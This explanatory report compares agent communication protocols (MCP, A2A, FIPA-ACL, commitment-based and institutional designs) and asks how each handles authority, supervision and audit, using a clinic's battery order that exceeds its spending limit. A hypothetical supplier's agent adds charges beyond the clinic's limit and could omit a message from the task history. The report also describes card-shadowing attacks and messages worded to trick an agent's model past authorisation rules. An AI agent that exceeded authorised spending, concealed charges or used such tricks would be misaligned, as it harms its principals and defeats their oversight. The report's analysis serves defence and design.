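# Interoperability and Governance in Communication Protocols for AI Agents

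## What is the difference between connecting agents and governing their exchanges?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by choosing its own actions and messages. Most agents today run on a large language model. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives a goal as text, drafts a plan, acts through software tools, reads the outcome and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A firm that has an agent book its staff's flights is that agent's principal, even if a second company wrote the software and a third runs the language model.

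Agents from different organisations can work together only if they share a protocol, a set of rules for the form and order of messages. Web browsers and servers, for example, use the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). Without a shared protocol, programmers have to write connecting code for each pair of agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers in finance and supply chains were writing this code again for every new vendor.

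A protocol provides interoperability, the ability of independently built agents to exchange messages and act on them. *Proposed Information Sharing Security Approach for Security Personnels* (2011) quotes a similar definition from the engineering association IEEE, which requires that systems be able to exchange information and use what they have exchanged.

Governance of exchanges consists of the rules, supervision and responsibility that determine whether and how agents may deal with one another. A protocol can work perfectly and leave most of this undecided. For example, an agent may receive a well-formed order and be technically able to fill it without being entitled to, because nobody with the authority to place the order has done so.

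### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server offers functions, such as searching a database or adding a calendar entry, and the agent's software calls them in a fixed format. In their July 2026 announcement of a new version, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software kits.

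Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a document that lists its skills, address and authentication requirements. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and follows the task's status until it finishes or fails. The A2A specification is written for agents that may be opaque, meaning their memory, tools and reasoning stay hidden from the agents they deal with.

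Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), points out that a client using A2A gets a card, a task number and a series of status reports, but no information about how the other agent does the work. That agent may well be calling its own tools over MCP in the meantime. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) explains that MCP is for finding out what an agent can do, while A2A is for finding out which agent can handle a given task.

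### Messages that arrive, parse and mean the same thing

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, divides interoperability into three levels and illustrates them with the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". At the communication level, the message reaches the other agent intact. At the syntactic level, the receiving agent can parse it because both sides use the same structure for requests. At the semantic level, both agents take it to mean the same thing. The example can fail at this level because there is a Springfield in Illinois and another in Massachusetts. Unless the receiving agent asks which one is meant, as a human travel agent would, it may book a flight to the wrong city.

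Older work on computer simulation uses a finer scale. *The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* (2009) sets out seven levels, from no interoperability to a shared model of the subject with its assumptions written down. *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (2026) turns these levels into tests and applies them to a supplier that reports its production capacity to an assembler. The assembler's system first has to read the capacity as a number in a known field, then recognize that the number is per eight-hour shift and convert it. At the top of the scale, the two firms have to agree on what counts as available capacity, such as whether it includes maintenance time. Otherwise they can share the number and the unit and still plan around different quantities.

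Current protocols handle the lower levels better than the semantic one. Yuan and colleagues find that most of the 18 protocols they surveyed define transport and message structure fairly well, but few give agents a built-in way to clarify a request or verify that they understand it the same way. They score MCP at zero on the semantic level. The survey is not quite consistent about A2A. It is listed in the comparison table as explicitly supporting clarification, but an earlier passage groups it with MCP among protocols that leave ambiguity unresolved. Yuan and colleagues based the scores on their reading of the specifications and did not test agents.

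*A reference model for interaction semantics* (2018) raises a more basic objection to sorting interoperability into levels. It argues that the seven-level model has no verifiable principle behind its ordering, and questions whether anyone could describe the meaning of a bank transfer without referring to some action the bank has to take. This seems right, at least for orders and payments. An agent that understands a purchase order understands that somebody will ship goods and somebody will owe money. The levels are still useful for sorting failures, but an agent can fully understand the debt that an order creates and still not have permission to create it.

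### An order in which every message is valid

Suppose a clinic allows its purchasing agent to spend up to €20,000. The agent finds a supplier's agent and orders 400 batteries at €45 each, which comes to €18,000. The supplier's agent passes the delivery to a carrier's agent, which adds express service for €3,500. The total is now €21,500, which is €1,500 over the clinic's limit.

A delegation chain is a sequence like this one, in which a principal authorises an agent, which passes part of the work to another agent, and so on. Suppose that every message along the chain arrives and parses, and that all three agents agree on which batteries and currency are meant and on what "express" means.

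An auditor who later collected all the messages could establish the item, the quantity, both prices, the times, and that the supplier's agent and the carrier's agent each accepted a task. If the agents authenticated themselves, the auditor could also tell which account or cryptographic key sent each message. But the auditor could not establish whether the clinic had authorised any of it. The €20,000 limit is an instruction inside the clinic and need not appear in any message. The messages also would not show whether the limit covers delivery as well as goods, whether anyone at the clinic wanted express service, or who had agreed to pay for it. They would not even show that something had gone wrong, since the clinic's purchasing manager might have approved the extra €3,500 if the clinic was about to run out of batteries.

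Part of the difficulty is where the numbers are. The table is based on the assumption that each agent passes on only what the next agent needs for its task.

| | Spending limit (€20,000) | Price of goods (€18,000) | Price of express service (€3,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's agent | Has it | Has it | Only if the supplier's agent reports it |
| Supplier's agent | Does not have it | Has it | Has it |
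| Carrier's agent | Does not have it | Does not have it | Has it |

To notice the overspend, someone needs both prices and the clinic's spending limit before the carrier sets off. The supplier's agent can add the prices but doesn't have the limit. The clinic's agent does, but it may not learn the second price until the invoice arrives. Each agent could correctly find its own part of the transaction in order and still miss the overspend.

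Four questions therefore remain open after communication has succeeded at every level.

1. May these agents deal with each other at all? The supplier's Agent Card shows what the supplier's agent offers and how to log in. It does not show that the clinic has approved this supplier, still less the carrier, which the clinic never chose.
2. Within what limits? Someone has to decide whether €20,000 means goods or everything, and whether the supplier's agent may add costs on the clinic's account.
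3. Who supervises? A person at the clinic might have to approve extras, or software might watch the running total. In the order as described, nobody does either.
4. Who answers for the result? The batteries will arrive, and the clinic, the supplier or the carrier will have to bear the cost of the express service.

Better understanding between the agents would help with the second question, since a clear statement that the limit includes delivery would remove one excuse for exceeding it. But the supplier's agent could understand the limit exactly and still exceed it, because its principal earns more from express orders or because nothing stops it.

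A commentary for the technology publisher O'Reilly describes companies asking these questions late. Three weeks after an enthusiastic launch, someone asks which agent authorised a $50,000 payment to a vendor at two in the morning. The commentary presents this as a recurring pattern from six months of watching corporate AI teams but documents no particular case, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. Its explanation is more useful. When connecting two companies' systems took a custom engineering project, people had to discuss who could do what as part of the work. A shared protocol removes the need for that project, so the discussion may not happen.

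Kang and Diponegoro make the general point that "coordination is not governance". Their examples are more ambitious than a purchase and involve groups of agents that must reach a joint decision, such as whether a system design meets compliance rules. They look for six things in a protocol: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail. A clinic that buys batteries does not need a vote, but it does need some form of membership (approved suppliers), escalation and audit, and on those points their list overlaps with the four questions.

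### Two meanings of "governance"

Writers on agent protocols also use "governance" in a different sense, to mean protocol stewardship, or control over what a protocol's specification says. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, argues that infrastructure needs "neutral governance", meaning that no single company should control the specifications. More than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors, and they would have reason to hesitate over a protocol that one rival could rewrite at will.

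A2A's move to the foundation in August 2026 changed its stewardship but not any purchasing agent's spending limit. The clinic could cut its limit to €10,000 tomorrow without consulting the foundation. A protocol could be stewarded well, with open meetings and balanced voting, and still carry exchanges that nobody supervises. A company could also impose strict rules on agents that communicate over a protocol one vendor owns. The foundation keeps these matters separate when it describes its projects. It assigns policy on agent traffic to a separate project, agentgateway, and describes another protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol, as the layer that authorises payments.

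Some definitions use "govern" more loosely. Sander and colleagues define a protocol as a set of rules that "governs" how programs communicate. In that sense every protocol governs, but only the form of the conversation.

### Where the distinction blurs

The protocols that connect agents already contain some governance, so the two can't be cleanly separated. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for companies that run many agents, comes close to separating them. In that design, MCP determines what an agent can know, A2A determines what it can negotiate with others, and a separate authorisation rule determines what it can do. This is a sensible plan for building a system, but it slightly oversimplifies the protocols.

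One difference is that a protocol can require agents to check authorisation without deciding what they may do. Under the A2A specification, an agent that serves requests must check authorisation on every operation, so that, for example, a client can list only the tasks it has a right to see. An agent can also stop during a task to ask for authorisation, and the request can pass back up the delegation chain until it reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that the check is compulsory, but that its boundaries are "not prescribed by the protocol" and that the specification leaves open what the resulting permission covers and how long it lasts. In the clinic's case, A2A would give the supplier's agent a standard way to pause before it accepted the express charge, but someone else would have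 to decide whether it must pause at €3,500 or at any other sum.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar limit. Its specification instructs developers to obtain a user's explicit consent before an agent invokes any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

A protocol also governs exchanges by determining what information its messages can carry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls MCP and A2A "governance surfaces" because what a protocol carries determines what a company can enforce. An agent cannot respect a spending limit it never receives. Limits written as free text are hard to check automatically, even if the clinic's agent writes "no more than €20,000 including delivery" in its message and a capable supplier's agent would probably read it correctly. AGNTCY notes that an A2A request has no standard field for naming the operation the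 client wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the content, and software that enforces rules by operation name has nothing to match.

Some definitions of interoperability also blur the distinction because they include much of governance. *Systems Interoperability Types* (2023) reviews earlier frameworks, several of which count organisational arrangements as a type of interoperability, and one of which also lists legal arrangements. Yuan and colleagues likewise include whether a step is permitted in their semantic level. Under such definitions, the clinic and the supplier are not fully interoperable until they have agreed on who may order what.

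It is more useful to ask who can decide each point than whether to label it connection or governance. A protocol's maintainers can create a field for a spending limit and require every agent to check it, though whether they should is disputed. They cannot set the €20,000 figure, because it depends on the clinic's budget and on how far the clinic trusts its agent.

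## Did earlier agent languages try to govern as well as connect?

Researchers were designing languages for software agents about thirty years before MCP and A2A appeared, and some of them wanted to regulate more than message format. The two best-known languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, labeled each message by what the sender was doing, such as asking, informing or proposing. FIPA-ACL also required agents to be sincere, but nobody outside an agent could check whether it complied. Other researchers worked on public commitments and electronic institutions, which come much closer to governing exchanges.

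### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in the early 1990s. Each KQML message has a performative, a label for the act the sender performs by sending it, such as "tell" for passing on a fact or "ask" for putting a question. The idea comes from the philosophy of language. An official who declares a couple married changes their legal status as well as describing it, and the designers of agent languages wanted messages to work the same way. Sander and colleagues note that developers could add performatives and build negotiations out of them. In practice, many dialects grew up, and KQML agents from different vendors could not interpret one another's messages.

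The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, set out to write a common standard. By June 2002 it had 56 members, both companies and universities. FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) defines 22 performatives, including "request", "inform", "propose" and "refuse". FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) lists the 13 fields that a message in its Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL) can have. Only the performative is compulsory. The clinic's order for 400 batteries could look like this:

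```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name clinic-purchasing)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name supplier-sales))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier-sales)
       (supply battery 400 (eur 18000))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology medical-supplies
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id clinic-0417
  :reply-with order-0417)
```

The language field identifies the grammar of the content, and the ontology field identifies the vocabulary that defines "battery". The protocol field names the sequence of messages the sender expects to follow. The last two fields let both agents distinguish this order from others they are discussing at the same time.

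None of the 13 fields holds a spending limit or a proof of authority. Developers could add their own fields if the names began with "X-", so the clinic could have written "X-spending-limit 20000". But FIPA did not define what such fields meant, and a supplier's agent could ignore this field and still comply with the standard.

### Meaning as belief and intention

FIPA tried to prevent dialects by giving every performative a formal definition. A definition has a precondition, which must hold before an agent sends the message, and an effect, which the sender hopes to bring about. When agent *i* informs agent *j* that a statement φ is true, they are:

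- Precondition: B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)
- Effect: B*ⱼ*φ

B*ᵢ*φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* believes either φ or its negation, and Uif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* leans toward one of them without being sure. So *i* must believe φ and must not already think that *j* has a view on it.

FIPA built most of the other performatives out of "inform". An agent that proposes a sale, for example, informs the other agent that it will intend to sell once the other agent wants it to and the stated conditions hold. "Request" has its own definition, under which the sender must believe that the receiver is the one who can carry out the action, and must not believe that the receiver already intends to. The sender does not have to be entitled to ask, so the clinic's order is a proper request whether or not anyone at the clinic approved it. The supplier's agent may refuse, and FIPA mentions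 "insufficient privilege" as a possible reason, but it does not specify who has which privileges.

These definitions also seem hard to enforce. Suppose the supplier's agent tells the clinic's agent that it has 400 batteries in stock, but it has only 150. The supplier's agent complied with FIPA-ACL if it believed the figure and broke the rules if it knew it was false. The clinic can't tell which happened, because it gets the same message and the same shortage either way.

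Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, made this objection in 1998, when FIPA's language was still a draft. Singh argued that a standard is useless unless people can tell which side failed to comply when an exchange breaks down. Inspecting an agent's code would not settle this. Most agents have no data structure labelled "beliefs", so anyone can claim anything about what they believe. Even two agents with identical belief structures can act differently because the rest of their programs differ. Compliance would therefore depend on the designer's description of the program, and a designer could comply by adding a comment that the program is correct.

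FIPA did not really answer this. In its 2002 standard, it conceded that conformance testing is "not a problem which has been solved". It also excluded from the standard's scope agents that have reason to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information. That is a large exclusion for a language meant for commerce, since a buyer's agent that reveals the most it is willing to pay will usually end up paying that amount.

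Singh also complained that the belief conditions rule out ordinary business talk. After haggling, an agent may want to close the deal by repeating "so the price is €45 each", but it isn't allowed to inform the other side of something it believes they already know. He further objected that KQML and the draft FIPA language could only state things and ask for things. They had no proper acts for promising, permitting, forbidding or appointing a representative, although one party gives or denies authority to another by permitting and forbidding. FIPA's final list of 22 acts still has no "permit". A clinic that wanted to let the supplier's agent add up to €2,000 for delivery would have had to put this in the message's content, with no guarantee that it would be understood.

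FIPA's explanations sometimes use more public terms than its formulas. In the explanation of "request-when", for example, an agent that accepts the request takes on a "commitment" that lasts until it acts, withdraws or receives a cancellation. The formula includes only what the sender intends the receiver to do.

### Public commitments

Singh's alternative was to define a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. Someone who bids at an auction owes the price even if they never meant to pay, and the auctioneer does not have to know what they were thinking. The usual notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. The supplier's offer creates this commitment:

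C(supplier, clinic, clinic pays €18,000, supplier ships 400 batteries)

*Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Chopra and Singh, 2025) specifies a similar sale with deadlines. The buyer has five units of time to pay after the offer, and the seller has five to ship after payment. If the units are days and the offer is made on 1 June, the clinic's purchase could go as follows.

| Event | Supplier's commitment |
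|---|---|
| 1 June: the supplier's agent makes the offer | Created, but nothing is due yet |
| 4 June: the bank transfers €18,000 | Detached: the condition is met and the supplier must ship by 9 June |
| 8 June: the supplier ships the batteries | Discharged |
| Alternatively, 9 June passes with no shipment | Violated |

If the clinic has not paid by 6 June, the offer lapses and nobody has broken a promise. If the supplier takes the money and does not ship, the violation triggers another commitment, to refund the clinic. An auditor can work this out from the messages and their times, without seeing either agent's code. This matters commercially because a supplier can prove that it complied without revealing its software.

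Commitments also show an auditor who owes the carrier for the express delivery. When the supplier's agent accepts the carrier's €3,500 service, it commits the supplier, not the clinic, to pay. To pass on the charge, the supplier would need a message in which the clinic's agent promised to cover it, and the agent sent no such message. The auditor still could not tell whether the clinic's agent had authority to commit the clinic to the first €18,000, because the notation records who owes a debt but not who may make commitments on the debtor's behalf.

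Commitments need a shared record, too. In their paper on *Kiko*, a system for programming agents, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) criticize earlier commitment-based designs for relying on a central store or failing to deal adequately with messages that arrive at different times. If the bank pays on 6 June and the supplier's agent learns of it on 7 June, the two sides may disagree about whether the offer had lapsed. The auditor also can't tell from a message reporting shipment whether the boxes were empty.

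### Electronic institutions

A commitment records who owes what but does not stop anyone from breaking it. From the late 1990s, Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra, Marc Esteva and colleagues developed electronic institutions, software counterparts of places like auction houses. They originally modeled these on a Spanish fish market, where buyers and sellers come and go but everyone follows the house rules.

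An electronic institution assigns each agent a role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer. It divides business into scenes, such as registration, bidding and settlement. Each scene has a script that determines which messages each role may send at each point. Norms connect the scenes, so that a buyer who wins a lot in the bidding scene must pay for it in the settlement scene. All these rules are external to the agents. Each agent communicates through a program, called a governor, that passes on permitted messages and holds back the others, so the institution can operate regardless of how an agent works or what it believes.

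The clinic, the supplier and the carrier could trade in such an institution. The clinic would register its €20,000 limit on arrival, and in the ordering scene the message accepting express delivery would be allowed only if goods and delivery together stayed below the limit. Since the total is €21,500, the governor would hold the message back before the carrier set off. This works because the institution has the limit and both prices, while no single agent had all three. But the clinic would still have to choose the limit and decide that it covers delivery, and all three firms would have to agree to trade there.

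Holding the message back is an example of regimentation, which makes a breach impossible. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves agents able to break rules but detects and penalises breaches. Under enforcement, the supplier's agent could order the express service, and the institution would record the overspend and charge the supplier €1,500 or suspend it.

Regimentation prevents the loss, but only for actions that pass through the institution, so a governor can't stop a lorry from arriving late. It also requires someone to have written the rule correctly in advance. If the clinic is about to run out of batteries and its purchasing manager is happy to pay the extra, a strict governor will block a purchase that everyone wants. Enforcement allows such exceptions, but it comes after the harm and depends on good records and a penalty that matters to the offender. For a purchase like the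 clinic's, the sensible design would probably regiment the total, let the manager raise it, and enforce the delivery date.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts this tradition with agents built on language models. In the older systems, norms were explicit and machine-readable, and software or other agents enforced them. Language-model agents mostly follow norms that are implicit in their training or that developers write in ordinary language. Later experiments tested whether explicit rules and penalties change how such agents behave.

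Singh's group has since built a form of regimentation into the agents' own communication software. Their protocols use BSPL, a language Singh introduced in 2011, which specifies what information a sender must already have and what information the message creates, rather than the order of messages. For example, a buyer must know the price before accepting, and acceptance and rejection both fix the outcome of the same sale, so only one can occur. In Kiko, a component called an adapter offers the agent only the messages that are possible at that moment and blocks incompatible sets of messages. Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way comply with the protocol and can still carry it out in every way it allows.

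Chopra and Singh count 658 such ways for a sale with three roles and six types of message, including one in which a trusting seller ships before the buyer accepts. But the protocol does not include the buyer's budget. In the Kiko example, the buyer's agent accepts any price below 20 because its programmer wrote that number into its private code. A clinic that used Kiko would have a well-ordered purchase but would still have to protect its €20,000 itself.

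### Why companies did not take up FIPA's standards

FIPA's members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM, BT and Sun Microsystems, and several platforms for building agents adopted its language. But FIPA never got the commercial support its founders had hoped for. The Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and an IEEE committee took over.

In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (1999), Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that arguments about semantics had monopolised the debate at the expense of practical issues that robust agent systems depended on. Christie and colleagues object that FIPA's ready-made protocols cover only a few patterns of interaction and define them by message order. Chopra (2025), in a message to a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), adds that FIPA specified those protocols in informal diagrams. FIPA itself warned developers that using its language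 without one of these protocols was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". It also gave no guarantee that agents would interoperate if they left out fields whose values seemed obvious from context.

These defects were real, but they may not be what kept companies away. The critics were researchers, and several had their own designs to promote, including Finin, who had led the work on KQML. There may simply have been little demand. In 2002 few companies had software that could negotiate with a stranger's software, and a company that only wanted to send orders could use fixed electronic forms. The effort of agreeing on an ontology for every trade may also have put people off. These explanations are conjecture. The reason FIPA failed matters today because capable agents are now common and a language model can read "400 batteries" without a formal ontology. If FIPA failed for lack of agents, parts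 of the old work deserve another try, but if it failed because its definitions were unworkable, only the later work on commitments and institutions does.

### What researchers in this tradition say about MCP and A2A

Several of them think developers are repeating old work. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) urges developers to build on existing research into commitments, coordination protocols and organisational structures instead of reinventing it. Chopra, who works at Lancaster University and has long collaborated with Singh, is harsher about the old standards than about the new ones. Writing to the W3C group, Chopra called the semantics of KQML and FIPA-ACL "ill-conceived" and asked the group not to repeat the mistake. The next day Chopra proposed the later protocol languages to another W3C group as a candidate for standardisation.

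Chopra and Singh's 2025 slides mention MCP only briefly and do not mention A2A. Chopra and Singh mainly criticize workflows, in which one program directs a series of steps and calls language models along the way. A workflow works within a company, but it does not fit a clinic, a supplier and a carrier, because their agents answer to different principals and cannot direct one another. They also consider language models too unreliable to be left to act on a user's behalf when an action can create or violate a commitment.

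The complaint about central direction is less fair to A2A, which exists to connect agents from separate organisations. The complaint about missing obligations does seem to apply, because a status report that a task is complete does not determine who now owes what to whom. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes the difference in technical terms, with FIPA-ACL built on performatives and MCP and A2A built on remote procedure calls, in which one program has another run a function and return the result.

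*Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* (Chopra, 2026), a panel slide, contrasts the "hard guardrails" of formal protocols with the "soft guardrails" of current agentic AI, which relies on natural language. *Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) combines the two. A user gives a language-model agent a goal, such as buying an item within a budget and having it delivered to an address. An adapter works out which messages the protocol allows, the model chooses one and fills it in, and the adapter checks the message before sending it. The paper demonstrates that such an agent can take part in several protocols, even at the same time, without special training.

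The budget is still a soft guardrail in this design. Joshi and colleagues leave the model to judge whether a price is right and whether a purchase serves the user's goal, so the clinic's limit would be one more instruction in a prompt. The clinic could do better by changing the protocol so that accepting an extra charge requires an approval code that only its finance office can issue. The adapter would then block the agent from accepting a charge without a code. Someone in the finance office would still have to check the charge against the budget, because the protocol checks only that the approval exists.

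This group's most direct test against current industry practice involved shopping. Google and its partners developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which businesses can use through A2A, MCP or ordinary programming interfaces, according to *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026). In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) rewrote UCP's checkout as a formal protocol and built agents that follow it. Those agents completed exchanges with agents that Google had implemented for the original. A company could therefore adopt a formal protocol without waiting for its trading partners to do the same, but its checks would then cover only the messages its own agent sends.

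## What do today's protocols settle, and what do they leave open?

FIPA's message format defined what it meant to request or inform, but it had no field for proof of authority. A2A messages can contain any text, with no formal meaning attached, but the receiving agent must authenticate the sender and check the sender's access rights on every request. MCP is stricter than A2A about the form of a request, because every tool call names a tool. It leaves consent to the application that runs the agent.

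A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY. In August 2026, a section on authorisation, numbered 7.6.4, was in draft and not part of the release. Some of the rules developers now quote come from this draft.

### One order over A2A

The clinic's purchasing agent first fetches the supplier's Agent Card, usually from a fixed path on the supplier's website. Under the A2A specification, the card must give the agent's name, a description, a version, the addresses where it accepts messages, and its skills. The card need not name the company behind the agent. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", and each one is little more than a name, a description and some tags. The clinic's agent has to use a language model or a routing table to work out for itself whether "medical consumables" includes batteries.

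The card can also list the ways a client may authenticate, such as an API key or an OAuth 2.0 token (a credential that a login service issues for limited access). The clinic's agent has to obtain the credential outside A2A and include it in every request. Between companies, according to AGNTCY, someone has to register the clinic's agent with the supplier's login service, exchange and manage a secret, and repeat the process for each new partner. Even if the agents can find each other in a second, the two IT departments may take weeks to set up access. But this registration is one of the few times people at both firms have a reason to discuss limits.

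The credential identifies an account or a piece of software, which may not be enough. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the cloud data company Eon describes moving three specialist agents of its in-house assistant behind A2A. The protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon would choose A2A again despite these gaps.

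Once it has a credential, the clinic's agent can send the order:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "clinic-0417",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please supply 400 batteries at €45 each.
                 We need them soon." }
    ]
  }
}
```

"ROLE_USER" only means that the message comes from the client's side; a human may never have seen it. The clinic could add its limit as structured data, since a message part can hold any JSON data. But the specification doesn't define what a field called "spendingLimit" means, so the field would have the same weakness as FIPA's "X-" fields.

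The supplier's agent can answer a small question directly. For an order, it would normally open a task and give it a number. The clinic's agent then follows the task by asking for updates, keeping a connection open, or registering an address for notifications. A task can be in one of eight states, and a ninth value is a placeholder for "unknown".

| State | Kind | What it could mean in the clinic's order |
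|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | Active | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the order |
| WORKING | Active | It is checking stock and arranging delivery |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | Paused | It needs a delivery address |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | Paused | It wants approval for the express charge |
| COMPLETED | Final | It reports that it has finished |
| FAILED | Final | The stock system returned an error |
| CANCELED | Final | The clinic's agent cancelled in time |
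| REJECTED | Final | The supplier's agent declined the order |

When the supplier's agent finishes, it attaches its output, such as an order confirmation, to the task as an "artifact" and sets the state to COMPLETED. A2A has no step in which the clinic's agent accepts or disputes the result, and a task in a final state takes no further messages. If the confirmation shows €21,500, the clinic's agent has to open a new task to complain.

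The clinic may also have trouble showing what the supplier's agent told it during the task. The agent that serves a task decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection can miss some updates. The specification warns developers not to treat messages as "a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". So the supplier's agent could mention the €3,500 in a status message while the clinic's agent was offline, then leave that message out of the history, and neither agent would have broken a rule. The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but does not require them or specify a format.

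The carrier doesn't appear in this exchange. The supplier's agent opens a separate task with the carrier's agent, under a different number, and A2A doesn't require the supplier's agent to tell the clinic.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

Everything above assumes that the clinic's agent has the supplier's real card. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, diverting orders to themselves. A signature is meant to defend against this. The supplier puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, and signs it with a private key. The clinic's agent rebuilds the same form and checks the signature against the supplier's public key. The check fails if even one character of the address has changed.

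This works only if the clinic's agent can identify the supplier's key. The signature can come with a link to the public key, and an attacker who signs a forged card can supply a link to a forged key. A client that accepts any linked key can confirm only that whoever wrote the card also signed it. A2A lets clients keep a list of trusted keys but does not require it. Signing is also optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

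A valid signature, checked with the right key, proves that the supplier issued this card and that nobody has altered it since. The card's description of the agent's skills could still be false, and the signature does not show whether the clinic has approved the supplier. Ghumare advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the key.

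The signed card has two other limits that matter for an audit. The signature covers only the card, and A2A messages have no signature field of their own, so the clinic couldn't use the card to show that the supplier's agent had quoted €45. The card also describes the agent that receives requests. The clinic's agent, as the client, doesn't need one, so the supplier has only the clinic's credential to identify it.

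### Pausing for permission

The state AUTH_REQUIRED is the closest A2A comes to supervision. (The specification's list of states defines it as a need for authentication, but the section on how to use it also covers human approval of a risky action.) Suppose the supplier has set up its agent to ask before it adds charges. Under sections 7.6.1 and 7.6.2 of the A2A specification, the exchange could go like this:

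1. The supplier's agent moves the task to AUTH_REQUIRED and attaches an explanation: express delivery will cost another €3,500.
2. The clinic's agent can approve the charge itself, take the question to a person or another agent, bargain, or refuse.
3. If the clinic's agent is itself working on a task for another agent, say the planning agent of a hospital group, it can move that task to AUTH_REQUIRED as well and so pass the question up the delegation chain.
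4. The hospital group's purchasing manager approves, and the approval goes to the supplier's agent, preferably through a separate secure channel.
5. The supplier's agent books the express service.

The separate channel in step 4 protects the approval. If the approval is a token sent back through the A2A messages, every agent along the way can read it and might use it. For developers who still send tokens this way, the specification recommends making each token usable only by the agent that requested it and encrypting sensitive tokens.

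But with a separate channel, the supplier's agent may resume work as soon as the approval arrives and, according to the specification, the client may not know that work has resumed. The clinic's agent could still count €18,000 as spent after the manager had agreed to €21,500. To avoid this, it has to keep checking the task or arrange for notifications.

In a well-designed system, a person would ultimately decide on the request, but the released text doesn't guarantee this. A client "may" pass the request on, to a person or to other software, or resolve it itself. A clinic that wants a human to approve every extra charge has to build that rule into its own agent.

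If the manager approves, the approval could cover only this €3,500 charge, express delivery at any price on this order, or express delivery on next month's order as well. The manager might also want to withdraw it an hour later. The released specification does not settle any of this. Section 7.5 calls authorisation logic "implementation-specific", and section 13.1 leaves the boundaries to each agent's own authorisation model.

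The draft section 7.6.4 puts this in writing. As AGNTCY quotes it, the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the approval. The agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to A2A has to define those. The draft also forbids an agent to treat the pause itself as permission for anything. Nor may the agent assume that an approval obtained during a pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the developer, the issuer or an extension provides for that. Ghumare presents both rules as part of the specification, but AGNTCY marks the section as a draft. The rules are sensible, and a developer who follows only the released specification could miss them.

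Two suppliers could treat the same "yes" differently and both comply. One might charge the €3,500 once and ask again next time, while another might record that the clinic accepts express charges and stop asking. The clinic's manager would see the same question in both cases, written in free text by the agent requesting permission.

AGNTCY considers the gap deliberate, and there is a reasonable case for leaving it. An OAuth token already has its own rules for expiry, and an approval in a hospital's finance system will have different ones, so a single definition in A2A might conflict with both. But without one, each pair of companies has to agree on what an approval means, which is the kind of one-off work that a shared protocol was meant to remove. Several groups are trying to fill the gap with standard credentials, including AGNTCY and the software company DSR Corporation (*OID4VC in Agent2Agent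 protocol*, 2026).

### Requests that name no operation

A supplier might want to let any registered client check stock but only approved clients place orders. A2A seems to allow this. The Agent Card can list "check-stock" and "place-order" as separate skills with separate security requirements, and section 7.5 includes "specific skills requested" among the things an agent may consider when authorising a request.

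No field in the request names a skill, so the supplier's agent has to interpret the message before it knows which rule applies. If the clinic's agent writes "We need 400 batteries at €45, can you do that by Friday?", it could be asking about stock or placing an order. The supplier's agent will probably use a language model to decide which, and the supplier then depends on the model's interpretation to decide how tightly to restrict that same model. A misreading, or a message worded to cause one, could get an order past a clearly written rule.

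Compare the request that an agent sends to a tool over MCP:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": {
      "item": "battery",
      "quantity": 400,
      "total_eur": 18000
    }
  }
}
```

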